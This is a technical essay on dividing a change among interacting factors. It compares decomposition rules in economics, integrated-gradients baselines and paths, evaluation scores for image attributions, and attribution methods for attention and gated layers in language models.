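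The log-mean rule also came close to the mean of all orders in seven of the ten sectors that de Boer compared. The exceptions were wholesale trade, retail trade and, to a lesser extent, the combined transport and communications sector. In these sectors, the results depend heavily on how an analyst treats trade and transport margins, the difference between what producers receive and what buyers pay. De Boer couldn't tell how Dietzenbacher and Los had treated them, so he tried two methods.

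The treatment of margins mattered in other sectors too. In computer services, the log-mean rule attributed 235 million guilders to the mix of final demand under one treatment and 274 million under the other, while the mean of the 24 orders was 253 million. The treatment of margins therefore changed the result more than the choice between the two rules did.

Dietzenbacher and Los also tested a shortcut that multiplies each factor's change by the averages of the other factors' 1986 and 1992 values. With two factors, this is Bennet's rule and leaves no remainder. With four, it leaves a remainder, but for labour costs this averaged less than 1% of the change. They warn that this apparent solution "only conceals the problem".

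A small remainder means that the shares nearly add up to the total change, but many different sets of shares can do that. For example, if three factors each grow by 10%, their product grows by 33.1%, and the midpoint formula leaves a remainder of only 0.025 percentage points. Yet under a one-at-a-time rule, each factor's share ranges from 10 points if it changes first to 12.1 points if it changes last.

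The symmetric rules agree for a similar reason. Suppose one factor grows by 10% and another by 20%, so their product grows by 32%. The first factor accounts for 10 or 12 of the 32 points, depending on the order. It accounts for 11 under the averaged-order rule and 10.99 under the log-mean rule. Both rules split the interaction term about equally, as does averaging one order with its reverse. When changes are moderate, the rules differ only in how they handle much smaller terms. They differ more when changes are very large, as in the purchasing example.

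Agreement among these rules is therefore weak evidence that their answer is correct, because they all assume that the factors should be treated symmetrically, and that assumption needs defending. An equal split is a reasonable convention when nothing distinguishes the factors, but sometimes the data do. Suppose yearly data showed that overall Dutch spending grew first and shifted towards restaurants later. Following that path would attribute about 53% of the rise in restaurants' labour costs to the mix of spending and 26% to its level. The averaged-order rule attributes 45% and 35% to them, and comparing it with other symmetric rules wouldn't reveal the difference.

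Recalculation can show that a conclusion depends on the rule, but not which rule is right, because the tables contain no measurement of a factor's true share. Dietzenbacher and Los recommend reporting the mean together with the range or standard deviation across all orders. The range is useful even to readers who accept the mean, because it shows which rankings could change.

### Dutch carbon emissions

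De Boer and Rodrigues compared the rules on a much smaller change. Carbon dioxide emissions from 60 sectors of the Dutch economy fell by 1.6% between 2004 and 2005, from 171,419 to 168,599 million kilograms. They divided the change among five factors.

For four of the five largest emitters, the averaged-order and log-mean shares never differed by more than 5 million kilograms. The differences were larger in electricity and gas supply, where emissions fell by 1,462 million kilograms.

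| Factor | Averaged-order rule | Log-mean rule |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per unit of output | −5,314 | −5,253 |
| Production techniques | 3,662 | 3,492 |
| Mix of final demand | −912 | −821 |
| Division of demand among types of buyer | 17 | 18 |
| Size of the economy | 1,115 | 1,102 |

The log-mean shares add up to −1,462, but the averaged-order shares add up to −1,432. One of the averaged-order shares is probably a misprint, because that rule is complete, meaning its shares should add up to the total change. De Boer and Rodrigues also applied the two rules to slightly different data, since they redistributed the changes in stocks only for the log-mean rule.

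They conclude that the methods yield the same results, but they compare only symmetric rules. A rough calculation suggests that results from single orders would differ more. In electricity and gas supply, lower emissions per unit of output reduced emissions by about 9%, while changes in production techniques raised them by about 7%. The interaction is therefore roughly 9% × 7% of the sector's 56,538 million kilograms, or about 350 million kilograms. The factor that changes later in the order absorbs all of this interaction, which equals nearly a quarter of the sector's total fall in emissions.

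### Gaps between groups

Order also matters when economists explain a gap between two groups with a nonlinear model. *An Extension of the Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition Technique to Logit and Probit Models* (Fairlie, 2006) examines why 73% of white adults aged 25 to 55 in the United States had a home computer in 2000, but only 43% of black adults did. A logit model converts a person's characteristics into a probability along an S-shaped curve. A rise in income changes the probability more in the middle of the curve than near the ends, so its effect depends on the person's other characteristics.

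Fairlie replaced the characteristics of black respondents with those of white respondents, one set at a time. Differences in marital status and children accounted for 2.89 percentage points of the gap between the two groups in the original order, but only 1.75 in the reverse order. The shares for education and income were slightly larger in the reverse order, and all the characteristics together explained 15.2 points in both orders.

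The choice of model can matter much more than the order. In earlier work on why black business owners left self-employment more often than white owners, Fairlie found that differences in assets explained 11% of the gap with a logit model and 114% with a linear model. White owners had about seven times as many assets, and the linear model doesn't sufficiently limit the effect of very large holdings on the probability of leaving.

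Fairlie suggests choosing a random order of the variables in each of many simulations and averaging the results, which approximates the averaged-order rule. Averaging one order with its reverse again gave similar figures. Nearly a thousand studies had used the technique by the time Fairlie returned to the problem in *Addressing Path Dependence and Incorporating Sample Weights in the Nonlinear Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition* (2017). Fairlie's web page *non linear decomposition code* offers both a fixed-order and a random-order program for the statistical package SAS, and users of Stata, another package, get random ordering by adding an option, so a result can still depend on the order in which someone typed the variables.

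#### A reference that responds to irrelevant variables

*Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) extends Neumark's pooled reference for pay gaps so that machine learning can estimate it from many characteristics. Among people with the same characteristics, reference pay is the average of men's and women's pay, weighted by the share of each sex. This avoids guessing what men would earn in jobs that only women do.

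The drawback is that characteristics with no effect on pay can appear to explain the gap. Flachaire and Picard give the example of long hair. Suppose men's log pay is 0.2 higher than women's regardless of hair, the sexes are equally numerous, and 90% of women and 10% of men have long hair. Long-haired people are then 90% women, so their reference pay is only 0.02 above women's pay, while that of short-haired people is 0.18 above it. Average reference pay is therefore 0.164 above women's pay for men and 0.036 above it for women, so hair appears to explain 0.128 of the 0.2 gap. It would explain none of the gap if men's or women's pay were the reference.

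Jann's remedy, adding an indicator for sex, also reduces hair's contribution to zero. Flachaire and Picard object to calling this a correction because it substitutes a different reference, which weights men's and women's pay by their shares of the whole sample. They are right about the substitution, but anyone who wants irrelevant characteristics to explain nothing has good reason to make it.

In their data on 712 Hispanic workers in Chicago, log pay was 0.143 higher for workers born in the United States than for those born abroad. With linear regression, the unexplained part was 0.066, 0.122 or 0.075, depending on whether the reference was the pay of foreign-born workers, the pay of native-born workers or the weighted average. Their preferred machine-learning estimates ranged from 0.108 to 0.134, but the standard errors, about 0.05 to 0.08, are too large to establish that the three references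 give the same result. The choice of reference made little difference for 29,217 American employees in 2012. The gap in log pay between men and women was 0.261, and the corresponding estimates of the unexplained part ranged from 0.269 to 0.288.

#### Opposite signs

In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where changing the reference group reverses a conclusion. They compared hospital deaths among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one dataset. Switching the reference group changed the sign of the explained or unexplained part in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer. Much of this may be noise, since only 2 of the linear regression reversals and 19 of the TabPFN reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level.

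In one of the significant cases, mortality among patients with moderately raised heart rates was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences in the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this gap when women were the reference group but −0.7 points when men were, although the second figure wasn't clearly different from zero.

Quintero and colleagues advise reporting both results, because averaging results with opposite signs hides information. Here the average is 0.7 points, which suggests that men arrived in slightly worse condition. A doctor who saw only the average wouldn't know that the same differences in condition predict higher mortality for men under the model fitted to women, but equal or lower mortality under the model fitted to men.

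## Tests on known systems and image classifiers

Unlike economists, researchers who explain models can train a network on a system whose equations they already know.

### The Lorenz equations

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified description of convection in a fluid that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Its three variables change at the rates

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

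dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Two of the rates contain a product of variables. The system is chaotic, and its states trace out a butterfly shape with two lobes.

The researchers trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They applied seven explanation methods to the network: the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through the network layer by layer), integrated gradients and exact Shapley values. The last two used the system's mean state as the baseline.

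The comparison used three references computed from the equations alone: the gradient of the true system, that gradient multiplied by the state, and that gradient integrated along the straight line from the baseline. Attribution methods agreed well with the reference that used the same kind of formula and poorly with the other kind. With one version of relevance propagation excluded, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with the mismatched one.

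The comparison tests whether the network learned the right gradients. It isn't evidence for the straight-line rule, because the third reference uses the same line and the same baseline, so the paper calls each reference a ground truth only for its own family of methods.

Surprisingly, the attributions could be furthest from their references where the network forecast best. Inside a lobe, small errors grow slowly, so a network can forecast well with the wrong gradients. Between the lobes, a small difference determines which lobe the system enters next. The network's gradients were closer to the true ones there, even though its forecasts were slightly worse.

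The study also shows that standard baselines can be odd choices. The all-zero state is an equilibrium that the moving system never visits. The mean state is little better. The equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so x and y each average zero in the long run. But if both are exactly zero, they stay at zero and z shrinks by about 49% over the forecast period. Attributions from the mean baseline therefore compare each forecast with one for a system coming to rest, which this system never does.

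Using a real state as the baseline doesn't remove the difficulty. If the baseline is x = y = −10 in one lobe and the input is x = y = 10 in the other, with the same z, the product xy is 100 at both points, so there is no change to divide. The straight path between them gives x and y zero each, but it runs through x = y = 0. Changing x first gives −200 to x and 200 to y.

### Paths through regions without data

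In 2020, Ward and colleagues argued that the straight line usually stays closer to real data than the one-at-a-time paths. They drew 600 points from two overlapping clouds centred on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict which of two classes a point belonged to. They explained the model's output at 20 points on the diagonal, using the 600 points as baselines. For the straight line, they used a version of integrated gradients that can handle the jumps in decision trees.

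At first, both rules gave the two inputs about equal credit. The researchers then retrained the model with extra points scattered evenly over a wider area, keeping the same baselines. With 100 extra points, the averaged-order rule gave the first input up to twice as much credit as the second, or slightly more. With 200, the first input got up to about six times as much. The straight-line rule's shares changed far less.

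Their explanation is that the one-at-a-time paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1) pass through (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the original data had almost no points and the model had to extrapolate, while the straight line passes through the middle, where there were many points.

That explains the instability, but the formula that generated the classes suggests another interpretation. The true probability of the second class is almost 1 at (1, 0) and almost 0 at (0, 1), so at the four corners it depends only on the first input. Applied to the true probabilities, the averaged-order rule therefore gives the first input nearly all the credit for the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Near the middle of the diagonal, the probability depends on the sum of the inputs, so the straight-line path gives each input about half the credit.

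The averaged-order shares were therefore moving towards their correct value as the model learned more. The straight-line shares were stable because they don't depend on the corners. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether the corners matter. A lender may well receive an application from someone with a high income and a short time in the job, even if the training data contain few such people. Ward and colleagues say they aren't arguing that one rule is better, although they recommend the straight line when there is no more meaningful path.

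### How researchers score attributions for images

For an image classifier, there are no simple equations to check the attributions against. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* showed in 2020 that judging them by eye is unreliable. It used pictures of handwritten digits, altered so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner indicated the digit, and a network trained on these pictures learned to rely on the patch. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, looked more sensible because it highlighted the digit.

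Most researchers therefore use a deletion score, which they compute as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with something uninformative, such as the mean colour or a blurred copy of the image.
3. Run the classifier and record the probability of the original class.
4. Repeat with more pixels until none of the original ones are left.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels replaced, and take the area under the curve.

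For the deletion score, a lower area under the curve is better because it means the ranking placed the important pixels near the top. The insertion score starts from the uninformative image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher area is better.

Half-deleted photographs look unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because information was lost. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) proposed DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, hoping that this effect would largely cancel out.

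### The baseline inside the score

The value that replaces a pixel acts as a second baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that insertion and deletion curves, like attributions, are sensitive to the choice of baseline.

With two inputs, we can see exactly how the two baselines interact. Let the subscript 0 mark the replacement values and 1 the actual ones. Deleting x first leaves an output of f(x₀, y₁), and deleting y first leaves f(x₁, y₀). The best deletion order starts with whichever input leaves less. Now suppose the attribution method uses the same values as its baseline. Under the averaged-order rule,

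share of x − share of y = f(x₁, y₀) − f(x₀, y₁).

For any function, the input with the larger share under the averaged-order rule is the right one to delete first, so this rule automatically gets the best possible deletion score. The straight-line rule also does so when the function is a product.

The same rule can fail with a different baseline. For xy at (2, 3), the baseline (1, 1) gives y an attribution of 3 and x an attribution of 2. Suppose the score deletes an input by replacing x with 0 or y with 2. Deleting x then reduces the output from 6 to 0, while deleting y reduces it only to 4, so the attributions rank the inputs in the wrong order for this score. They are still correct for the comparison with (1, 1), but the score uses different replacement values.

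The 2020 study found signs of this in a real network. It ranked the pixels of 1,000 photographs using several baselines and deleted the top-ranked ones. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise generally did best, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them. The study raises the question of whether noise baselines would improve in the same way if the test replaced pixels with noise.

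*Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that deletion scores vary greatly with the replacement value, while insertion scores vary much less. It also finds that the replacement values that remove more information about the deleted pixels tend to make the image look less natural, so none is neutral.

These scores use only the ranking of the inputs, which is a more basic limitation when dividing a product. In the running example from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the straight-line rule assigns 2 to x and 3 to y, the log-mean rule assigns 1.93 and 3.07, and changing x first assigns 1 and 4. All three rank y first, so a deletion test gives them the same score.

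### New paths for integrated gradients

Researchers nevertheless use these scores to compare paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* criticizes the straight-line path for introducing every detail of a photograph at the same rate. Network outputs change erratically in response to fine texture, so the attributions become noisy.

The spectral method subtracts the baseline from the photograph and uses singular value decomposition to split the result into layers. Each layer is one pattern down the columns multiplied by one pattern along the rows. The largest layers usually contain broad shapes, and the smallest contain texture and noise. The path adds the layers from largest to smallest, with some overlap. With full overlap, the path is a straight line from the baseline to the photograph.

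The table compares it with other paths on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, using the network ResNet-18.

| Method | Path | Purpose | DiffID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | all pixels change in proportion | simplicity | 0.159 |
| Manifold | follows images that a generative model can produce | avoids unrealistic images | 0.160 |
| Adversarial | starts from an image altered to fool the network | avoids choosing a blank image | 0.164 |
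| IG² | follows steep gradients | avoids stretches where the output is flat | 0.182 |
| Guided | moves pixels with small gradients first | avoids noisy gradients | 0.251 |
| SAMP | searches for a path that concentrates the credit | avoids scattered attributions | 0.288 |
| Blur | goes from a blurred copy to the sharp image | restores detail gradually | 0.312 |
| Spectral | adds broad shapes before details | avoids noise from texture | 0.342 |

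The spectral path had the highest DiffID in seven of nine comparisons across three datasets and three networks. But several of the methods compared change the baseline as well as the path, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the path. A separate test on 500 ImageNet photographs isolates that effect for three of the methods.

| Path | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
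| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Switching from a zero to a blurred baseline nearly doubles the straight-line path's score and brings it within 0.01 of the blur method's score in the earlier table. This suggests that most of the blur method's advantage comes from its starting point. The spectral path scores 0.19 higher than the straight line with a zero baseline but only 0.01 higher with a blurred one. With a mean baseline, it scores lower than the guided path.

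The paper presents the small spread of the spectral scores as robustness to the baseline. The scores are robust, but the attributions could still differ a lot between baselines, since each baseline compares the model's output with a different reference point.

The spectral path can also change the brightness of a pixel that is black in both the baseline and the image, which the straight line can't do. For example, suppose an image has four pixels, with brightness 2 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, and the baseline is black. The largest layer sets the last pixel to about 0.35, and the remaining layer brings it back to 0. Because the pixel changes along the path, it can receive credit or blame. That could help with the black parts of a killer whale, but giving credit to an input whose value is the same in the baseline and the image violates Sun and Sundararajan's stronger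 version of Dummy.

How well the method works depends on the kind of data. When the researchers applied it to text, adding the large layers strictly first scored lower than a path close to the straight line on three of four combinations of model and dataset. They also state that their path is optimal only in how closely it approximates the image at each stage, and that this doesn't make the attributions faithful.

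#### A path through predictions

*FRInGe* defines its path in the space of predictions instead of images. It starts with the probabilities the classifier assigns to the photograph and takes the shortest route to equal probabilities for all classes, where distance measures how easily two sets of probabilities can be told apart statistically. At each step, it adjusts the pixels to bring the prediction closer to the next waypoint on this route, while limiting the size of the adjustment and penalising rough patterns. It then adds up the gradients times the pixel changes, as any path method does.

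The aim is to avoid picking a baseline image and to spread the steps evenly over the change in the prediction. On a straight line, that change often happens within a short stretch.

The researchers compared their method with ten others on six networks. No method was best on every score. The results below are for three path methods and SmoothGrad on ResNet-18. SmoothGrad just averages the gradients at noisy copies of the photograph.

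| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.415 | 0.178 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.477 | 0.122 |
| FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.130 |
| Blur | 0.563 | 0.096 |

The blur method scored best on both measures for all six networks. These measures replaced deleted pixels with blurred ones, which the paper acknowledges may have favoured a path made of blurred images. SmoothGrad also beat the straight-line path on both, although it follows no path from a baseline and its attributions don't add up to any particular change in output. A method can therefore score well without satisfying completeness, let alone dividing interactions correctly.

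In an additional test without the penalty on rough patterns, the method scored 0.347 on insertion and 0.207 on deletion, worse than the straight line. Its main theoretical innovation was the statistical distance between predictions, but the method needed smoothing to do well on a test that replaces pixels with smooth ones. The researchers also tuned their settings on some of the evaluated photographs, partly to improve these two scores. The full method took 55 seconds per photograph on ResNet-18, compared with 3 seconds for a 300-step straight line.

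### Scores that use the sizes

*FRInGe* had its clearest success on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which takes the sizes of the attributions into account. As pixels are deleted, this score compares the fraction of the total attribution that remains with the fraction of the output change that remains, and penalises any gap. An insertion version does the same as pixels are added. *FRInGe* had the highest insertion score on five of the six networks.

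Such a score could in principle distinguish between ways of dividing a product, but the running example shows that the score has a path built into it. From (1, 1) to (2, 3), the output rises from 1 to 6. If y ranks first, deleting it lowers the output to 2, so 20% of the change remains. The penalty is zero if x has 20% of the credit, which is the split of 1 and 4 from changing x first. The straight-line split gives x 40% and incurs a penalty.

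Insertion has the opposite effect. Restoring y first raises the output from 1 to 3, or 40% of the change, so insertion penalizes a split that gives y 80% of the credit more than one that gives it 60%. Each test changes the inputs one at a time and compares the attributions with the credits from its own order, so a researcher who reports only one of the two has in effect picked an order.

Another test replaces the highest-ranked pixels throughout the training data and trains a new network on the result, so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar. The spectral path did best on this test too. But retraining can measure what is in the data instead of what the original network does. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a network that uses one of two nearly identical inputs and ignores the other. A method that correctly credits the first input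 would do badly, because the new network can use the second.

Another test checks whether the attributions fall on the object in the photograph. It needs no replacement values, but the edge detector would have scored higher than expected gradients on the digit images where a corner reveals the label.

### Known answers for products

Instead of using a trained network, researchers can write down a function for which they know the correct way to divide the output among the inputs. But if the function is a product of its inputs, they first have to define which division is correct.

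*XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small test models, includes one in which a yes-or-no input c changes the weight on another input x. It defines the correct attribution by setting inputs to a baseline of zero. Suppose the weight is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1, and take x = 2 and c = 1, where the output is 6. If we reset one input at a time, as the collection does in another of its tests, the correct attributions are the effects of removing each input, 6 for x and 4 for c. These add up to 10. A complete method's attributions must add up to 6, the change in output from the baseline, so every complete method fails this test however it divides the interaction.

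*CAS* (2026) simulates an outcome that depends on three yes-or-no interventions and on products of them. It computes the outcome for all eight combinations, then defines each intervention's true share as its contribution averaged over every order in which the interventions can be added. If two interventions together add an extra 0.9, each gets 0.45 of it by definition. The benchmark can therefore test how well someone estimates the outcomes from data, but not whether dividing the extra equally is right.

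People can disagree about the right attribution even when they know the function. Yang and colleagues consider a function that equals x + 3y while both inputs are at most 1, and 3x + y when both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5), integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 2.5 to x and 3.5 to y. They call this misleading because x has three times the weight of y at that point, and they recommend baselines that resemble the input. But the attributions correctly describe the function's rise from 0 to 6, since most of it happened while y had the larger weight. Yang and colleagues are asking how the function behaves near the input, and the gradient alone is enough to show that.

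Some questions about a product have known answers that don't depend on a rule for dividing it among its inputs. Janizek and colleagues generated data from the sum of all pairwise products of five inputs, and checked whether different methods ranked the interactions correctly. Integrated Hessians did best. Such a test needs a baseline, but it doesn't require deciding how much of each interaction belongs to which input. A similar test could check that unused inputs get zero attribution, or that the attributions predict how the output changes when a particular input changes by a stated amount.

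To test the division itself, the system would have to supply the path, as the Lorenz equations could. Researchers could take two states that the simulation passes through a short time apart, use the earlier one as the baseline, and integrate the true system's gradient along the recorded trajectory between them. This would give a single set of shares for how the forecast changed over that time, using only states that occurred in the simulation. They could then measure how far the straight-line and averaged-order shares are from these shares, and whether the gap grows as the two states move apart.

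## Products inside language models

We can also look for products directly in a network's formulas. Nearly all language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a list of numbers, its activations. In every layer, attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and an MLP block transforms the activations at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing activations. Much of this computation consists of weighted sums, which are easy to attribute, but attention heads multiply in two places and most recent MLP blocks in a third.

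### Where a transformer multiplies

When a head updates position i, it computes a query qᵢ from the activations there, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from the activations at every position j it can read. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the remaining steps as

score: aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ

weight: sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aᵢₖ)

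output: oᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼvⱼ.

The dot in the first line means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The middle step, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third product is in the MLP block, where a gate controls how much of a signal passes:

gated output: h = g(z) × u.

Here z and u are different weighted sums of the same activations, and g is a function such as SiLU, which equals z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

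Whether these formulas are multilinear depends on which quantities we treat as the inputs.

| Result | Inputs | Multilinear? |
|---|---|---|
| Score | queries and keys | yes |
| Head's output | weights and values | yes |
| Head's output | scores and values | no, because of softmax |
| Gated output | g(z) and u | yes |
| Gated output | z and u | no, because of the curve g |

The straight-line and averaged-order rules agree in the multilinear cases and can differ in the others. Suppose a head reads two positions whose scores and values are all 0, so each position has a weight of 0.5. Then one position's value rises to 4 and its score rises to 4.6, which raises its weight to 0.99. The head's output rises from 0 to 3.96. The averaged-order rule credits 0.98 to the score and 2.98 to the value. The straight-line rule credits 0.55 to the score and 3.41 to the value, because most of the weight's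 rise happens while the value is still small. If we treat the weight as the input instead of the score, both rules credit 0.98 to the weight and 2.98 to the value.

The gate has a similar effect. Near zero, SiLU(z) is about z/2 + z²/4, so the gated output SiLU(z)u contains the term z²u/4, which the two rules divide differently.

The problem gets worse when the inputs are the activations themselves, because queries, keys and values are all computed from them. A score is a quadratic function of the activations, and the two rules still agree on quadratic functions. Multiplying the score by a value would make the result cubic even without softmax, and cubic functions can include terms like x²y, on which the rules can disagree.

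### A weight times a value

Take one position with an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, so it adds 2 to the head's output. The straight-line rule gives these shares:

| Baseline weight | Baseline value | Change | Share of the weight | Share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The zero baseline splits the output equally between the weight and the value, but softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. If four positions have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.25, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for measuring how giving this position more weight changed the head's output. The value is the same in both cases, so the weight gets credit for the whole change.

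This calculation leaves out the other three positions, whose weights must fall by 0.25 in total. If their values are also 4, the head's output stays at 4, even though the favoured position's own term grew by 1.

Edin and colleagues call a related effect attention self-repair. In their example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the score of either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing both lowers it to 0. The individual removal effects are therefore zero, as they were for the spam filter with two suspicious words. The gradient is also zero, because the effect of slightly raising a score is the position's weight times the difference between its value and the head's output. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every text they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per text depending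 on the model and dataset.

### From one layer to the next

Apollo Research applies integrated gradients between neighbouring layers, with the earlier layer's activations as the inputs and a single activation in the later layer as the output. Its rotation argument implies that all the credit in any single example can go to the direction of the activation vector itself, so finding features that the network reuses requires many examples.

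When a network's input moves in a straight line, its hidden activations generally follow a curve, so a straight line through a hidden layer usually isn't a sequence of activations the network would produce. Conductance, a method from 2018, integrates along that curve. Lundstrom and colleagues describe it as accumulating the flow of gradients through a neuron.

A third version is common in the search for circuits, which are small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. Activation patching tests a component directly. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace the component's activation with its value from a slightly altered prompt, and measure the change in output. This is a removal effect with the altered prompt as the baseline. It takes a separate run for every component, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which multiplies the difference between the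 two activations by the gradient.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) replaces that gradient with an average of gradients taken along a straight line from the altered prompt's token embeddings to the original's. Token embeddings are the activations that enter the first layer. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), the purpose is again to avoid relying on a single gradient where the output is flat.

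EAP-IG multiplies the component's total change by the average gradient, which isn't the same as integrating along the component's own curve. Suppose a gated layer multiplies a gate a by a signal b, and that a follows t² and b follows t as the embeddings move from start to finish. The product then rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | Share of a | Share of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line between the layer's activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
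| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| EAP-IG | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

The missing sixth may not matter to researchers who only want to rank components, but conductance and EAP-IG can also produce different rankings.

In *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that integrated gradients can't be applied to attention weights alone, because the model computes the weights from the same features as everything else. That seems too strong, since conductance credits weights and values separately even though they change together. But they are right that changing the weights while holding the features fixed can put the model in a state that no prompt produces.

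### Equal shares and fixed attention

A plain gradient counts a component twice if it affects both factors of a product. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an activation X equals 3, the query is 4X = 12 and the key is 5X = 15, so the score is 180. Multiplying X by the gradient gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360. Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), therefore halves the gradient at all three kinds of product. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) does the same at gates, using a form of attribution patching that replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation.

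Halving is exact only if the baseline is zero. If X rises from 1 to 3, the score rises from 20 to 180, a change of 160. Multiplying the gradient at the end point by the change in X gives 240, and half of that is 120. If the attention weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and the value stays at 4, the output changes by 1, but halving gives only 0.5. Circuit searches normally use another prompt as the baseline, so this problem arises routinely. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that halving is too coarse for a component that mainly affects one of the two factors.

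Another family of rules treats the attention weights as constants, so the values get all the credit. In the example with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, the value gets 2, the same as with a baseline where the weight is already 0.5. Jafari and colleagues list such a rule as a way to preserve the total credit from layer to layer. Queries and keys get no credit under these rules, even if the model's answer depends on which word a head attends to, and if only the weight changes, nothing gets credit.

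*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) contrasts a rule of this kind, CP-LRP, with AttnLRP, which also sends credit back through the weights to the scores. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives AttnLRP's softmax rule by multiplying each score by its gradient. If Rⱼ is the credit that weight j has received, this gives

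credit to score i = aᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, but the rule depends on it. Suppose the scores are 1.1 and 0, and only the first position has a nonzero value. The first score gets all the credit. If we subtract 1.1 from both scores, the head's output is the same, but the second score gets all the credit. Measuring each score from a baseline score would avoid this.

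### Agreement with direct interventions

Jafari and colleagues compared their method with activation patching on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to" with "Mary". The altered prompts swapped the two names. The table gives the correlations with activation patching over 100 pairs of prompts.

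| Model | Gated? | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | no | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | yes | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2-7B | yes | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma2-2B | yes | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

GPT-2 Large, which shows the most striking gain, has no gates to apply the half-rule to, and the researchers used no special rule for attention in any of the models. Its gain must therefore come from their treatment of other nonlinear steps, such as the rescaling of activations before each layer, rather than from dividing products differently. Even in the gated models, the table doesn't separate the effect of the half-rule from the effects of those other changes.

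Edin and colleagues tested halving by removing it from GIM. They measured how much a model's confidence fell when they removed the words with the most credit. Without halving, this measure was lower on a set of yes-or-no questions, going from 0.59 to 0.09 for Gemma-2 2B and from 0.72 to 0.47 for Llama-3.2 3B. This is good evidence that some correction for double counting improves the ranking of words, but it doesn't show that equal shares are the right amounts.

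GIM also did well on a benchmark for finding circuits. One of the benchmark's two scores measures how much of a model's performance survives in circuits of various sizes. GIM averaged 2.13 on this score, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for the version with a single gradient. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer. GIM and EAP-IG were about equal on the other score, which ignores the signs of the attributions.

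Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the ranking reversed when they checked the numbers for individual components. For the five components with the largest patching effects, they expressed each method's average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the table's factual task, the model is asked for a fact, and one token is replaced with a random one.

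| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Second-order correction, 5 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 17.3% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | too slow | 3.5% | 30.6% |

GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Zhang and Wang don't regard this as a failure, since GIM aims to find connections that matter jointly, while activation patching changes one component at a time. When self-repair occurs, a method that correctly measures the joint effect must give different results from one that measures individual effects.

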